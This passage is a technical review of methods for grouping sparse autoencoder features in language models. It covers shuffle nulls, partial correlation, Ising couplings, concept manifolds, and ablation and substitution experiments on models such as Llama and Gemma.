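Comparing features after training cannot separate two concepts that are already mixed in a single feature. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 383,000 training sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject matter. They used a hidden common cause to make pairs of concepts correlate, such as positive sentiment and science, and then trained SAEs and other methods on the model's activations. Most methods became worse at identifying the individual concepts once the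 correlation exceeded 0.5, as did classifiers trained with the correct labels.

### Shuffles and other corpora

A *null model* shows what the table would look like without the structure of interest. The simplest one shuffles each column separately, which preserves every feature's firing rate. For the injury and money features, this gives values of phi within about 0.003 of zero, so the real value of 0.17 is more than 50 standard deviations away. The shuffle rules out chance, but it also destroys the topics, so it can't test whether the topic explains the link.

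Shuffling only within topics preserves each feature's firing rate in football texts and in other texts. The shuffled tables then have an average phi of 0.17, the same as the real table, so topic accounts for the average correlation. An analyst without topic labels can instead shuffle each column within documents, which preserves how often each feature fires in each document. Any correlation above the level in these shuffled tables comes from features firing on the same tokens.

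This null assumes that the tokens within a document are interchangeable, which is doubtful for a manual that alternates between prose and code. It can also be too strict. Two features that fire on random words in French documents co-occur no more often than the null predicts, yet "French" may be the concept they share. The analyst can't use statistics to decide whether to remove a common cause or study it.

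The choice of null can decide the result. Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, used an AI system to test hypotheses about models trained on gene activity. About 27 hypotheses had positive results against their main null, but fewer than 15 passed against every type of null. For example, the model's arrangement of genes contained more loops than shuffled data in 11 of 12 layers, but none of 24 tests was significant against a null that rewired the links between neighbouring genes while preserving each gene's number of links.

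One of Kendiukhov's stricter nulls is especially relevant to SAE features. It sorts gene pairs by how strongly their activity correlates and shuffles the "regulates" and "doesn't regulate" labels only among pairs with similar correlations. An analyst could likewise compare a pair of SAE features with other pairs that co-occur in documents equally often.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses *knockoffs*, synthetic columns that imitate the correlations among the real features but have no additional link to the label. A feature passes if it predicts the label clearly better than its knockoff. When the label was the sentiment of film reviews, 129 of 512 features from Pythia-70M passed, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. That target depends on the assumption that the features are normally distributed, but sparse autoencoder features are zero on most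 inputs. The test also measures each feature's link to a label, so it wouldn't show which features belong together.

Repeating the analysis on another corpus helps only if the second corpus doesn't have the same link. Even if just 1% of the new texts are about football, the phi of the two features falls only from 0.17 to 0.10. A better check is to collect texts in which the suspected causes occur separately, such as software manuals and cookery forums. Mueller and colleagues note that even a few examples in which two concepts don't vary together make it possible, in theory, to separate them.

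### Conditioning on the other features

The remedies so far need topic labels, document boundaries or new texts. Partial correlation uses the other columns of the table instead. *A Partial Correlation Spike-and-Slab Estimator for Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models* (2026) describes it as the dependence between two variables that doesn't pass through the remaining ones. If $\Omega$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, then, as *An integrated method for clustering and association network inference* (2025) states, the partial correlation is

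$$r_{jk\mid\text{rest}}=-\frac{\Omega_{jk}}{\sqrt{\Omega_{jj}\,\Omega_{kk}}} .$$

How well this works depends on how well the other features record the topic. For the injury and money features:

| Other features in the table | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17 |
| One that fires on half of the football inputs and nowhere else | 0.09 |
| One that fires on exactly the football inputs | 0 |
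| 98 more features like the original two | 0.01 |

The last row is encouraging because the 98 features together record the topic well, although none does alone. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) treats SAE features as the components of a topic model, which suggests that many dictionaries contain topic information of this kind.

If no feature records the common cause, conditioning can't remove its effect, which appears as a link between the features it influences. *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning* (2026) describes a partial remedy that splits the inverse covariance matrix into a sparse part for direct links and a low-rank part for hidden causes. It works best when there are only a few hidden causes and each affects many variables. A cause that affects only two or three features would look much like a direct link.

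Conditioning also weakens the links between duplicates. Ten near-copies with pairwise correlations of 0.95 have partial correlations of only 0.11, because the other eight copies account for almost everything any two share. With exact duplicates, the covariance matrix has no inverse. An analyst looking for redundant features should therefore keep the ordinary correlations as well.

### The Ising model

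Partial correlation indicates conditional independence exactly when the data are normally distributed. Bhalla and colleagues argue that SAE features are too far from normal, so they record only whether each feature fires and use an *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_j$ be 1 if feature $j$ fires and −1 if it doesn't. The model gives each combination of firing and silent features the probability

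$$p(s)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\sum_{j<k}J_{jk}\,s_js_k+\sum_j h_js_j\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The *field* $h_j$ represents feature $j$'s own tendency to fire. It is strongly negative for a rare feature and positive for one that fires almost everywhere. The *coupling* $J_{jk}$ is positive if two features tend to fire together given the state of all the others, and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

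For a single feature, the formula becomes

$$\log\frac{P(s_j=1\mid\text{rest})}{P(s_j=-1\mid\text{rest})}=2h_j+2\sum_{k\ne j}J_{jk}\,s_k .$$

This is a logistic regression of one feature on all the others, so an analyst can estimate the couplings one feature at a time. When feature $k$ starts firing, the odds that feature $j$ fires change by a factor of $e^{4J_{jk}}$.

If the table has only two features, the coupling has a simple formula in terms of the four counts:

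$$J_{jk}=\frac14\log\frac{n_{11}\,n_{00}}{n_{10}\,n_{01}} .$$

| Pair, in 100,000 inputs | Phi | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries and money | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Golden Gate (100 firings) and bridges (1,000), 99 shared | 0.31 | 2.32 |
| French and German (1,000 firings each), 1 shared | −0.01 | −0.58 |

Firing rates limit phi but not the coupling. The coupling is large for the nearly nested pair and clearly negative for the two language features, whose phi is almost zero. But the injury and money features have a substantial coupling, which would disappear only if the model included features that indicate the topic.

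A coupling of zero means that two features are independent given the rest, provided every combination of features can occur. A TopK SAE breaks this condition. If exactly $K$ features fire on every input, the sum of all the products $s_js_k$ never changes, so adding the same number to every coupling doesn't change the probabilities. The data therefore can't determine which couplings are positive. In practice, the fitting method penalises large couplings, which selects one solution. The problem is less severe for BatchTopK SAEs, which fix only the average number of features per input.

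### Three ways to cover a curved concept

Bhalla and colleagues use couplings to study curved concepts such as dates and temperatures, which they call concept manifolds. They distinguish three ways in which features can cover a manifold:

| Arrangement | What fires at each point | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | The same small set of features everywhere | Mostly positive |
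| Shattering | A different feature for each patch | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | A changing set of overlapping features | Mixed |

Shattering and dilution are both forms of *tiling*, in which each feature covers only part of the shape. To classify a group, Bhalla and colleagues count each positive coupling as 1 and each negative one as −1, then average over all pairs. A small group with an average near 1 indicates capture, a large group with an average near −1 indicates shattering, and a large group with an average near 0 indicates dilution.

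These signs are less clear for a real SAE, because its features can't be negative. For example, three features can cover a circle centred on zero, with two firing at each point. This is as compact as such an SAE can be, yet within the circle each pair of features has a phi of −0.5, meaning they fire together less often than chance. If the concept appears in 1% of all inputs, the same pair has a phi of about 0.5 over the whole table, because both features fire only when the concept is present.

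Dilution can also occur among features that form a regular grid. Bhalla and colleagues found features for years that respond to the last digit, firing once every ten years, and others that respond to the decade. An idealised century would need ten features of each type. Of their 190 pairs, 90 would never fire together and 100 would fire together for one year each. If the couplings had matching signs, the average would be 0.05, which counts as dilution.

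### The test with 48 shapes

To test the method on data with known answers, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 artificial manifolds, six versions each of eight types, including circles, spheres, spirals and Möbius strips. Each of the two million training examples was the sum of points from four randomly chosen manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. They trained 512-feature TopK SAEs on these examples, with $K$ between 3 and 25.

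The SAEs shared features between unrelated shapes at low $K$ and activated many redundant features for each point at high $K$. They were best at capturing shapes compactly near $K=4$, but the couplings matched the true groups most clearly when $K$ was around 8 to 16. The shapes need 2.6 dimensions on average, so four of them need about ten, which may explain why the couplings matched best at a higher $K$. Bhalla and colleagues applied the Louvain algorithm to the absolute values of the couplings to group the features. Rebuilding the data from these groups recovered the form of every type of shape, including in SAEs that had not captured the shapes compactly.

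This is good evidence that couplings can reassemble a divided concept. It doesn't test whether they can avoid grouping concepts that only share a topic, because the four shapes in each example were chosen at random, so no two tended to appear together. A harder test would make certain circles and spheres occur together, as injuries and money do in football texts, and check whether the algorithm kept them apart.

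### Results for Llama

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B activations from 500 million tokens of text. They examined nine concepts, including colours, days, years, temperature, age and the formality of a text. For each concept, they selected features one at a time to rebuild its shape and measured how much of the variance they explained. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions in the shape, so the SAEs hadn't captured the shape with a compact set of features.

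Individual features covered overlapping stretches. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an article by Goodfire, the company behind the study, uses temperature as an example. A feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the scale, and a feature for extreme heat fires at the other. In three types of SAE, Dalili and Mahdavi also found features that covered only part of a circle or helix.

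The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained had different individual features, but the shapes that each SAE's features covered together were very similar. This agrees with the retraining results of Gerasimov and colleagues.

### Five measures, nine features

Bhalla and colleagues found that Ising couplings and conditional co-activation group the parts of a curved concept better than Pearson correlation or decoder cosine, but their test was small. They used labelled data to select the three most relevant features for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature), then checked whether a plot of the similarities showed three distinct blocks. They also tried a fifth measure, pointwise mutual information.

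The result agrees with the limits on correlation between features with different firing rates. But nine features make only 36 pairs, nine of them within a concept, and a different choice of features or concepts could change the ranking. Colours, days and temperature are also easy to tell apart, although days and temperatures appear together in weather forecasts.

Conditional co-activation doesn't adjust for the other features, yet it was one of the two best measures, so such adjustment can't be the main reason for success in this test. The two measures more likely did well because neither has phi's ceiling. Conditional co-activation is 0.18 for the injury and money features, compared with a firing rate of 0.02, so it would link them. The test shows that some measures are better at finding the parts of a concept, but it gives little evidence about how well they ignore a shared topic.

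With an SAE of 32,768 features, Bhalla and colleagues also recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. A dictionary of that size has 537 million possible couplings, and many pairs of features fire together too rarely to give a good estimate of their coupling. The researchers call this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable", because many features respond to a mixture of things, and describe it as a workaround until better tools exist.

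Members of the same team have since built the groups into training. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaced single features with blocks of directions that switch on together and can take negative values. On artificial shapes, these blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun say that the SAE did worse even when they could choose as many of its best directions as a block contains. However, *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out that using blocks doesn't ensure that training will put a whole concept into one of them.

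### One divided concept or two rivals

Bhalla and colleagues ignore the signs of couplings when they form groups, so two features that exclude each other can be as closely linked as two that fire together. This helps to group cold weather with extreme heat, which are parts of one scale. French and German also have a strong negative coupling, but most people would call them two concepts. They could also be called two values of one concept, language, and the coupling would be the same under either description.

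Intermediate inputs can help show whether features divide a continuous scale. If they do, neighbouring features should both fire near the boundary between them, while distant ones should never fire together. The analyst can run prompts such as "Today it's … degrees outside" with steadily rising numbers and see whether one feature fades as the next grows stronger. The features for years and temperature overlap in this way. French and German have no similar scale between them, and a text that mixes them switches from one to the other.

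A negative coupling may have neither explanation. Feature absorption, for example, gives the general bridge feature and the Golden Gate feature a strongly negative coupling, although every text about the Golden Gate Bridge is about a bridge. Features for individual words also exclude each other, since a token can't be both "the" and "of". An algorithm that ignores the signs could group dozens of these word features only because they exclude each other.

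Decoder directions can also identify sharded copies of a single feature. Replacing the French feature with the German one, or the cold feature with the heat one, would change what the SAE adds to the activation, so a negative coupling alone is not evidence that either feature is redundant.

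## Testing groups by removing or adding features

Firing patterns and decoder directions can suggest that two features are redundant, but they don't show how the model uses either one. To find out, researchers change features while the model runs and measure how its output changes.

### Removing one feature, then both

To ablate feature $i$, a researcher subtracts its contribution, $h_i d_i$, from the activation and runs the later layers on the result. The researcher measures the effect, such as the drop in the model's score for the correct next word, then does the same for feature $j$ alone and for both features together. In these invented examples, the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, and the numbers are drops in the scores for two words.

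| Pair | Remove the first | Remove the second | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | "bridge" 0.1 | "bridge" 0.1 | "bridge" 3.0 |
| Distinct features | "bridge" 2.0 | "Francisco" 1.5 | "bridge" 2.0, "Francisco" 1.5 |

Removing either backup feature alone barely lowers the score, because the other keeps it up. Removing both lowers the score by 3.0, far more than 0.2, the sum of their separate effects. An analyst who tested one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters. The distinct features affect different words, and removing both combines their separate effects.

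Additive effects don't prove that features are distinct, however. Suppose two exact duplicates each contribute a strength of 1 along the same direction, and the score for a word depends on their total strength $s$. The outcome depends on how the later layers use that total:

| Score as a function of $s$ | Score with both | Drop with one removed | Drop with both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4\min(s,1)$ | 4 | 0 | 4 |
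| $2s$ | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| $4\max(s-1,0)$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If one contribution is enough for the full score, removing either duplicate alone has no effect. If the score rises in proportion to the total, the duplicates' effects add up, as they would for distinct features, but both change the score of the same word. If both contributions are necessary for the score, each feature seems indispensable. An analyst therefore has to compare which outputs change as well as how much they change.

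Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed SAE features from Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, and measured how features in a later layer changed. Removing two features for the same biological process together typically had 74% of the summed effects of removing each alone, and removing three had 59%. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but it is the opposite of the backup pattern, in which the joint effect is larger than the sum. The removed features may overlap, or the first removal may change the later features so much that further removals can add little. The one trio that combined two different processes had 56% of its summed effects, which suggests that the shortfall has little to do with sharing a concept.

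### Replacing one feature with another

Removing two features together can't show whether they are redundant or distinct if they never fire on the same input. At least one of them is inactive on every input, so the effect of removing both always equals the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, even if both features have the same direction.

A substitution test checks whether two features are redundant. On an input where feature $i$ fires, the researcher removes its contribution, $h_i d_i$, and adds $h_i d_j$, which is feature $j$'s direction at the same strength. Suppose the score for the correct word is 5.0 and falls to 3.0 without feature $i$. If adding feature $j$'s direction raises the score to 4.8, the substitution recovers 90% of the loss. If the score stays near 3.0, or a different word's score rises instead, the features are distinct in that context. The researcher then runs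 the test in the other direction, replacing feature $j$ with feature $i$'s direction on inputs where feature $j$ fires.

A substitution test needs to score more than one word, because a general bridge feature might restore "bridge" in a text about the Golden Gate Bridge but not "Francisco". Zhang and Wang's experiment with the two determiner features came close to a substitution test, but it added both directions where neither feature was firing, instead of adding each direction where the other feature fires.

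*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) tests SAE features that represent first names by swapping them in maths problems. Each time one name's feature fires, the researchers turn it off and add the feature for another name. They then check whether the model drops the old name, uses the new one and still reasons as well as before. A successful swap shows that the two features have the same role in a sentence but carry different information, so they are not redundant.

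Substitution can also mislead when it adds a direction where that direction doesn't normally occur. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites earlier work in which such an edit changed a model's behaviour through a dormant pathway, one the model wasn't using for the task. A substitute could therefore restore the right answer through a different pathway.

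### Causal similarity

Suvorikova and colleagues turn the comparison of single ablations into a measure of similarity. Let $F(a)$ be the model's output scores when the activation is $a$. Removing feature $j$ changes them by

$$e_j = F(a-h_jd_j)-F(a).$$

The *causal similarity* of two features is

$$s_{jk}=\frac{E[e_j\cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{E[\lVert e_j\rVert^2]\;E[\lVert e_k\rVert^2]}} .$$

It is 1 if the two removals always change the output in the same direction and in the same proportion, and −1 if they always change it in opposite directions.

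For a small change in the activation, the output changes roughly in proportion. If the matrix $J$ contains the slopes of all the output scores, then $e_j\approx -h_j\,Jd_j$. If $J$ is also the same for every input, the vectors $Jd_j$ and $Jd_k$ are constants, so they come out of the averages, leaving

$$s_{jk}\approx \rho_{jk}\times\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k).$$

The first factor, $\rho_{jk}$, is the activation cosine, which measures how similarly the two features fire. The second is the cosine between their decoder directions after the later layers have transformed them. If the activation cosine is 0.5 and the cosine between the transformed directions is 0.8, the causal similarity is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

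Since the second factor can't exceed 1, the causal similarity can't exceed the activation cosine. Even without either assumption, the causal similarity is zero for features that never fire together, so ablation on natural inputs, like correlation, can't find sharded duplicates. Ablation does work well for testing whether features that fire together do the same thing. The cosine of the transformed directions doesn't have this limitation, because it ignores when the features fire. It is in effect a substitution test for small changes.

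The approximation also can't represent features that back each other up. If the output responds in proportion to every change, the effect of removing two features is always the sum of their separate effects. In the earlier example with the saturating score, removing either feature alone has no effect, so their causal similarity is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, and the redundancy can only be detected by removing both.

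Neither assumption is safe for a real model. Removing a strong feature is a large change, and Suvorikova and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function $F(z)=z+Kz^3$. Its slope at $z=0$ is 1, so if the slope were constant, subtracting 1 would lower the output by 1. With $K=10$, the output falls by 11.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, provide evidence against a constant $J$. Using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, they removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the changes in the output scores. Few features pushed the output in one consistent direction. Features for facts, such as the country a city is in, had more regular effects, though usually along several directions. Features involved in copying had scattered effects, as one would expect if the word to be copied keeps changing. Two features with the same function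 could therefore seem different just because the analyst tested them on different texts.

Firing and direction both matter when researchers compare the effects of ablating features. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained SAEs with different seeds on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and matched their features by decoder direction. Li then removed a feature and, separately, its match, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of the matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

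The same error, measured at the layer where the SAE sits, has a simple formula:

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho .$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the activation cosine and $r$ the ratio of the two features' overall strengths. With equal strengths, a pair needs $c\rho$ of at least 0.875 to pass. If two features have identical directions but never fire together, the error is 2 and the pair clearly fails. This calculation mispredicted the result at the output for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting, so an analyst could use it to screen many pairs with little compute and run the full model only on the promising ones.

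### Swapping countries, words and verbs

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) grouped features by correlation and then tested the groups by intervention in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They used Gemma 2 2B with an SAE of 16,384 features at each layer. In a typical prompt, they gave the capitals of three countries and asked for the capital of a fourth. From each layer, they kept every feature that was among the five strongest on any token of the prompt. They linked features in adjacent layers whose correlation across the prompt's tokens was above 0.9, dropped features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general text, and treated each connected component as a group.

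To test a group, they set its features to zero and amplified those of another group. With a prompt about China's capital, for example, removing the China group and amplifying the Nigeria group should change the answer from Beijing to Abuja. They could also change the relation, such as from capital to language, or change both at once. The success rates were:

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
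|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The country results are strong evidence that correlation can find groups of features that control what the model says about a concept. Deng and colleagues tested these groups on prompts in a different format from those used to find them. The verb results are much weaker. Changing only the relation to synonym, antonym or past tense never worked. When the verb changed too, the success rate was 2% for synonyms and zero for antonyms and past tense. Deng and colleagues think this may be because these relations are too broad for one small group of features.

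They also repeated the country experiment using only the most influential feature for each concept and relation. The success rates fell to 83%, 83% and 75%, so the other features in a group contribute something, though not necessarily different information. Much of the content of activations persists from one layer to the next, so a group that spans many layers could contain several features that represent the same concept. Changing the whole group may also work better partly because it is a bigger intervention. Comparing it with an equally large change along one feature's direction would help to separate these explanations.

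Correlations are weak evidence that a group represents a single concept. In a prompt where the country appears once, features that fire only on that token have a correlation of 1, whether they respond to China, Asian countries or capital letters. Deng and colleagues reduced this problem for countries and translation by keeping only features that recurred across prompts. They also chose the groups partly by hand, using feature descriptions or the effects of ablation, and combined several groups for some tasks. The success rates therefore apply to selected groups, not to every component above the threshold.

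To check specificity, Deng and colleagues measured accuracy on questions that the removed groups shouldn't affect. The unmodified model answered every question correctly.

| Groups removed | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb transformation | 73% | 64% | 63% |

Removing the country groups mostly affects their own task, but removing the verb groups also damages unrelated answers. A feature group can therefore have a large effect on its own task and still affect others.

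### Neurons that influence the same predictions

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) grouped neurons by their influence on predictions. They ran ten million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B. For each prompt, they estimated every neuron's influence by multiplying its activation by the slope of the predicted token's log-probability with respect to that activation, and kept the five most influential neurons in each layer. They then linked neurons that were influential on the same prompts more often than expected by chance, and used community detection to form groups.

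Each group was tested on new prompts by comparing the model's next-token probabilities before and after an intervention. The difference was measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities don't change and grows as they differ more. A group is *necessary* if setting its neurons to zero gives a divergence of at least 0.7. It is *sufficient* if the divergence stays at or below 0.2 when the group is kept and the other neurons in the same layers are set to zero, except for 17 "always on" neurons, which are influential on more than 20% of prompts. Sufficiency also requires that removing all the neurons in those layers, apart from the always-on ones, changes the prediction. Otherwise, any group would be sufficient in a layer that doesn't affect the prediction.

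One group has six neurons, one in each of six layers, and promotes words that start with a vowel when the prompt ends in "an". On 8,000 such prompts, removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave 0.053. The group is also specific to the article "an", which ended 99.7% of the prompts on which the full group passed the tests.

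Shilov and colleagues then took 100 prompts on which the group passed and tried all 64 on/off combinations of its six neurons. The other neurons in those layers stayed off, except for the always-on neurons.

| Neurons removed from the group | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All except layer 14 | 0.68 |
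| All six | 4.56 |

In this backup pattern, the layer-14 neuron produces most of the group's effect when it is the only one left, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Divergence exaggerates joint effects somewhat, because for small changes it grows with the square of the change in the scores. Two equal effects that simply added up would therefore give about four times the divergence of one. Removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 together raises divergence by much more than that.

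The six neurons are therefore partly redundant in effect for this task, but they may not be elsewhere, since a neuron can respond to many concepts and the experiment covers only words after "an". Groups found in the same way can also have quite different structures. In a seven-neuron group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Joint influence alone can't show whether a group's members can substitute for one another or are each necessary.

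Groups of up to 128 neurons passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. That share fell to about 3% when Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer. In a smaller experiment, choosing the top neurons by activation instead of influence reduced the share from 9.9% to between 2.5% and 2.7%, slightly below the 2.9% for shuffled groups. The shuffled groups had an advantage because they still contained neurons chosen for their influence, but the result suggests that strong joint activity may not identify groups that matter for the output. SAE features might give a different result, since they are much sparser than neurons.

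### How ablation can mislead

Shilov and colleagues set neurons to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a model component. Researchers can instead use the component's average or its value on a comparable input.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure how far each choice of replacement value moves a neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on a false one. Setting it to the midpoint, 3, removes the distinction, and setting it to 2 makes the true statement look false. Setting it to 0 puts it three times as far below the midpoint as a false statement does, so the resulting damage reflects an exaggerated false signal as well as the loss of the true one.

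Zero is a more natural value for an SAE feature, which is inactive on most inputs. But setting every bridge feature to zero when the model processes a text about bridges may produce an activation that never occurs in normal use. This problem is likely to grow with the size of the group.

Later layers may also make up for a removal. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same for individual attention heads across several model families. The compensation was generally incomplete, but it varied between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect. A feature may therefore be important even if ablating it has little effect, because its backup may be in another layer, outside the group being tested.

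Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this apparent repair comes from components that were already opposing the removed signal. Suppose one neuron raises a score by 5 and a later neuron responds by lowering it by 2, leaving a net score of 3. Removing the first neuron also ends the second one's response, so the score drops by 3 instead of 5. The researchers tested 81 later components in four language models judging whether statements were true, and 52 of them counteracted earlier signals in this way.

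A counterweight can look like a backup in a joint test. In the example, removing the counterweight alone raises the score by 2 and removing the other neuron alone lowers it by 3, so the separate losses add up to 1. Removing both lowers the score by 3, which is more than that sum, even though neither neuron can replace the other. An analyst should therefore call two features backups only if each also has little effect when removed alone.

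Features can also cancel each other. If one adds the vector (1, 5) and another adds (1, −5), their sum is (2, 0). Removing one changes the second coordinate from 0 to 5 or −5, while removing both leaves it at 0 and changes the activation much less. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes groups of features that jointly reconstruct the direction of greatest variance in the activations. These features rarely recur when the SAE is retrained, but they account for 2 to 66 times their share of the total ablation effect. In the models tested, removing only the parts of the most influential features that were perpendicular to that direction caused 88% to 100% of the damage. The large effects therefore seem to come from disturbing a cancellation rather than from losing the information that the features jointly represent.

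SAEs add a further complication because they never reconstruct activations perfectly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that replacing an activation with an edited reconstruction mixes the effect of the edit with that of the reconstruction error. Deng and colleagues made such replacements at every layer. Li avoided mixing the two effects by subtracting a feature's contribution from the original activation, and Hoang and colleagues did so by using the unedited reconstruction as their baseline.

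Good controls rule out some of these explanations. Hoang and colleagues removed nine features that fired on nearly all prompts of a word-matching task, and accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar firing rates and strengths left accuracy at 93.6% on average, so the drop wasn't just due to the size of the change. Testing whether a removal affects only one task also requires a second task that the model can do. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) used an arithmetic task on which GPT-2 Small scored 0% before any ablation, so no removal could have lowered its accuracy.

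### Effective groups that mix concepts

A group can pass a well-controlled test and still contain several concepts. If an analyst tested the question-and-answer and software features only on forum threads about software, removing both would probably harm the predictions, and keeping only those two might preserve many of them, so the pair could count as necessary and sufficient. But predictions on a software manual would need only the software feature, and predictions on a cookery forum would need only the question-and-answer feature. The analyst has to remove each feature separately in texts like these to see the difference.

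Some of the groups in Shilov and colleagues' study promote the vocabulary of a whole topic, such as football or abstract algebra. Such a group affects the output, but its neurons may promote different words within the topic.

Deng and colleagues' failed cases also show that a group can have a clear effect that doesn't match its label. When they amplified the group for the verb "sink" and asked for the past tense of another verb, the model answered "sought" in one case and "slid" in another. They suggest that the group may represent words beginning with "s".
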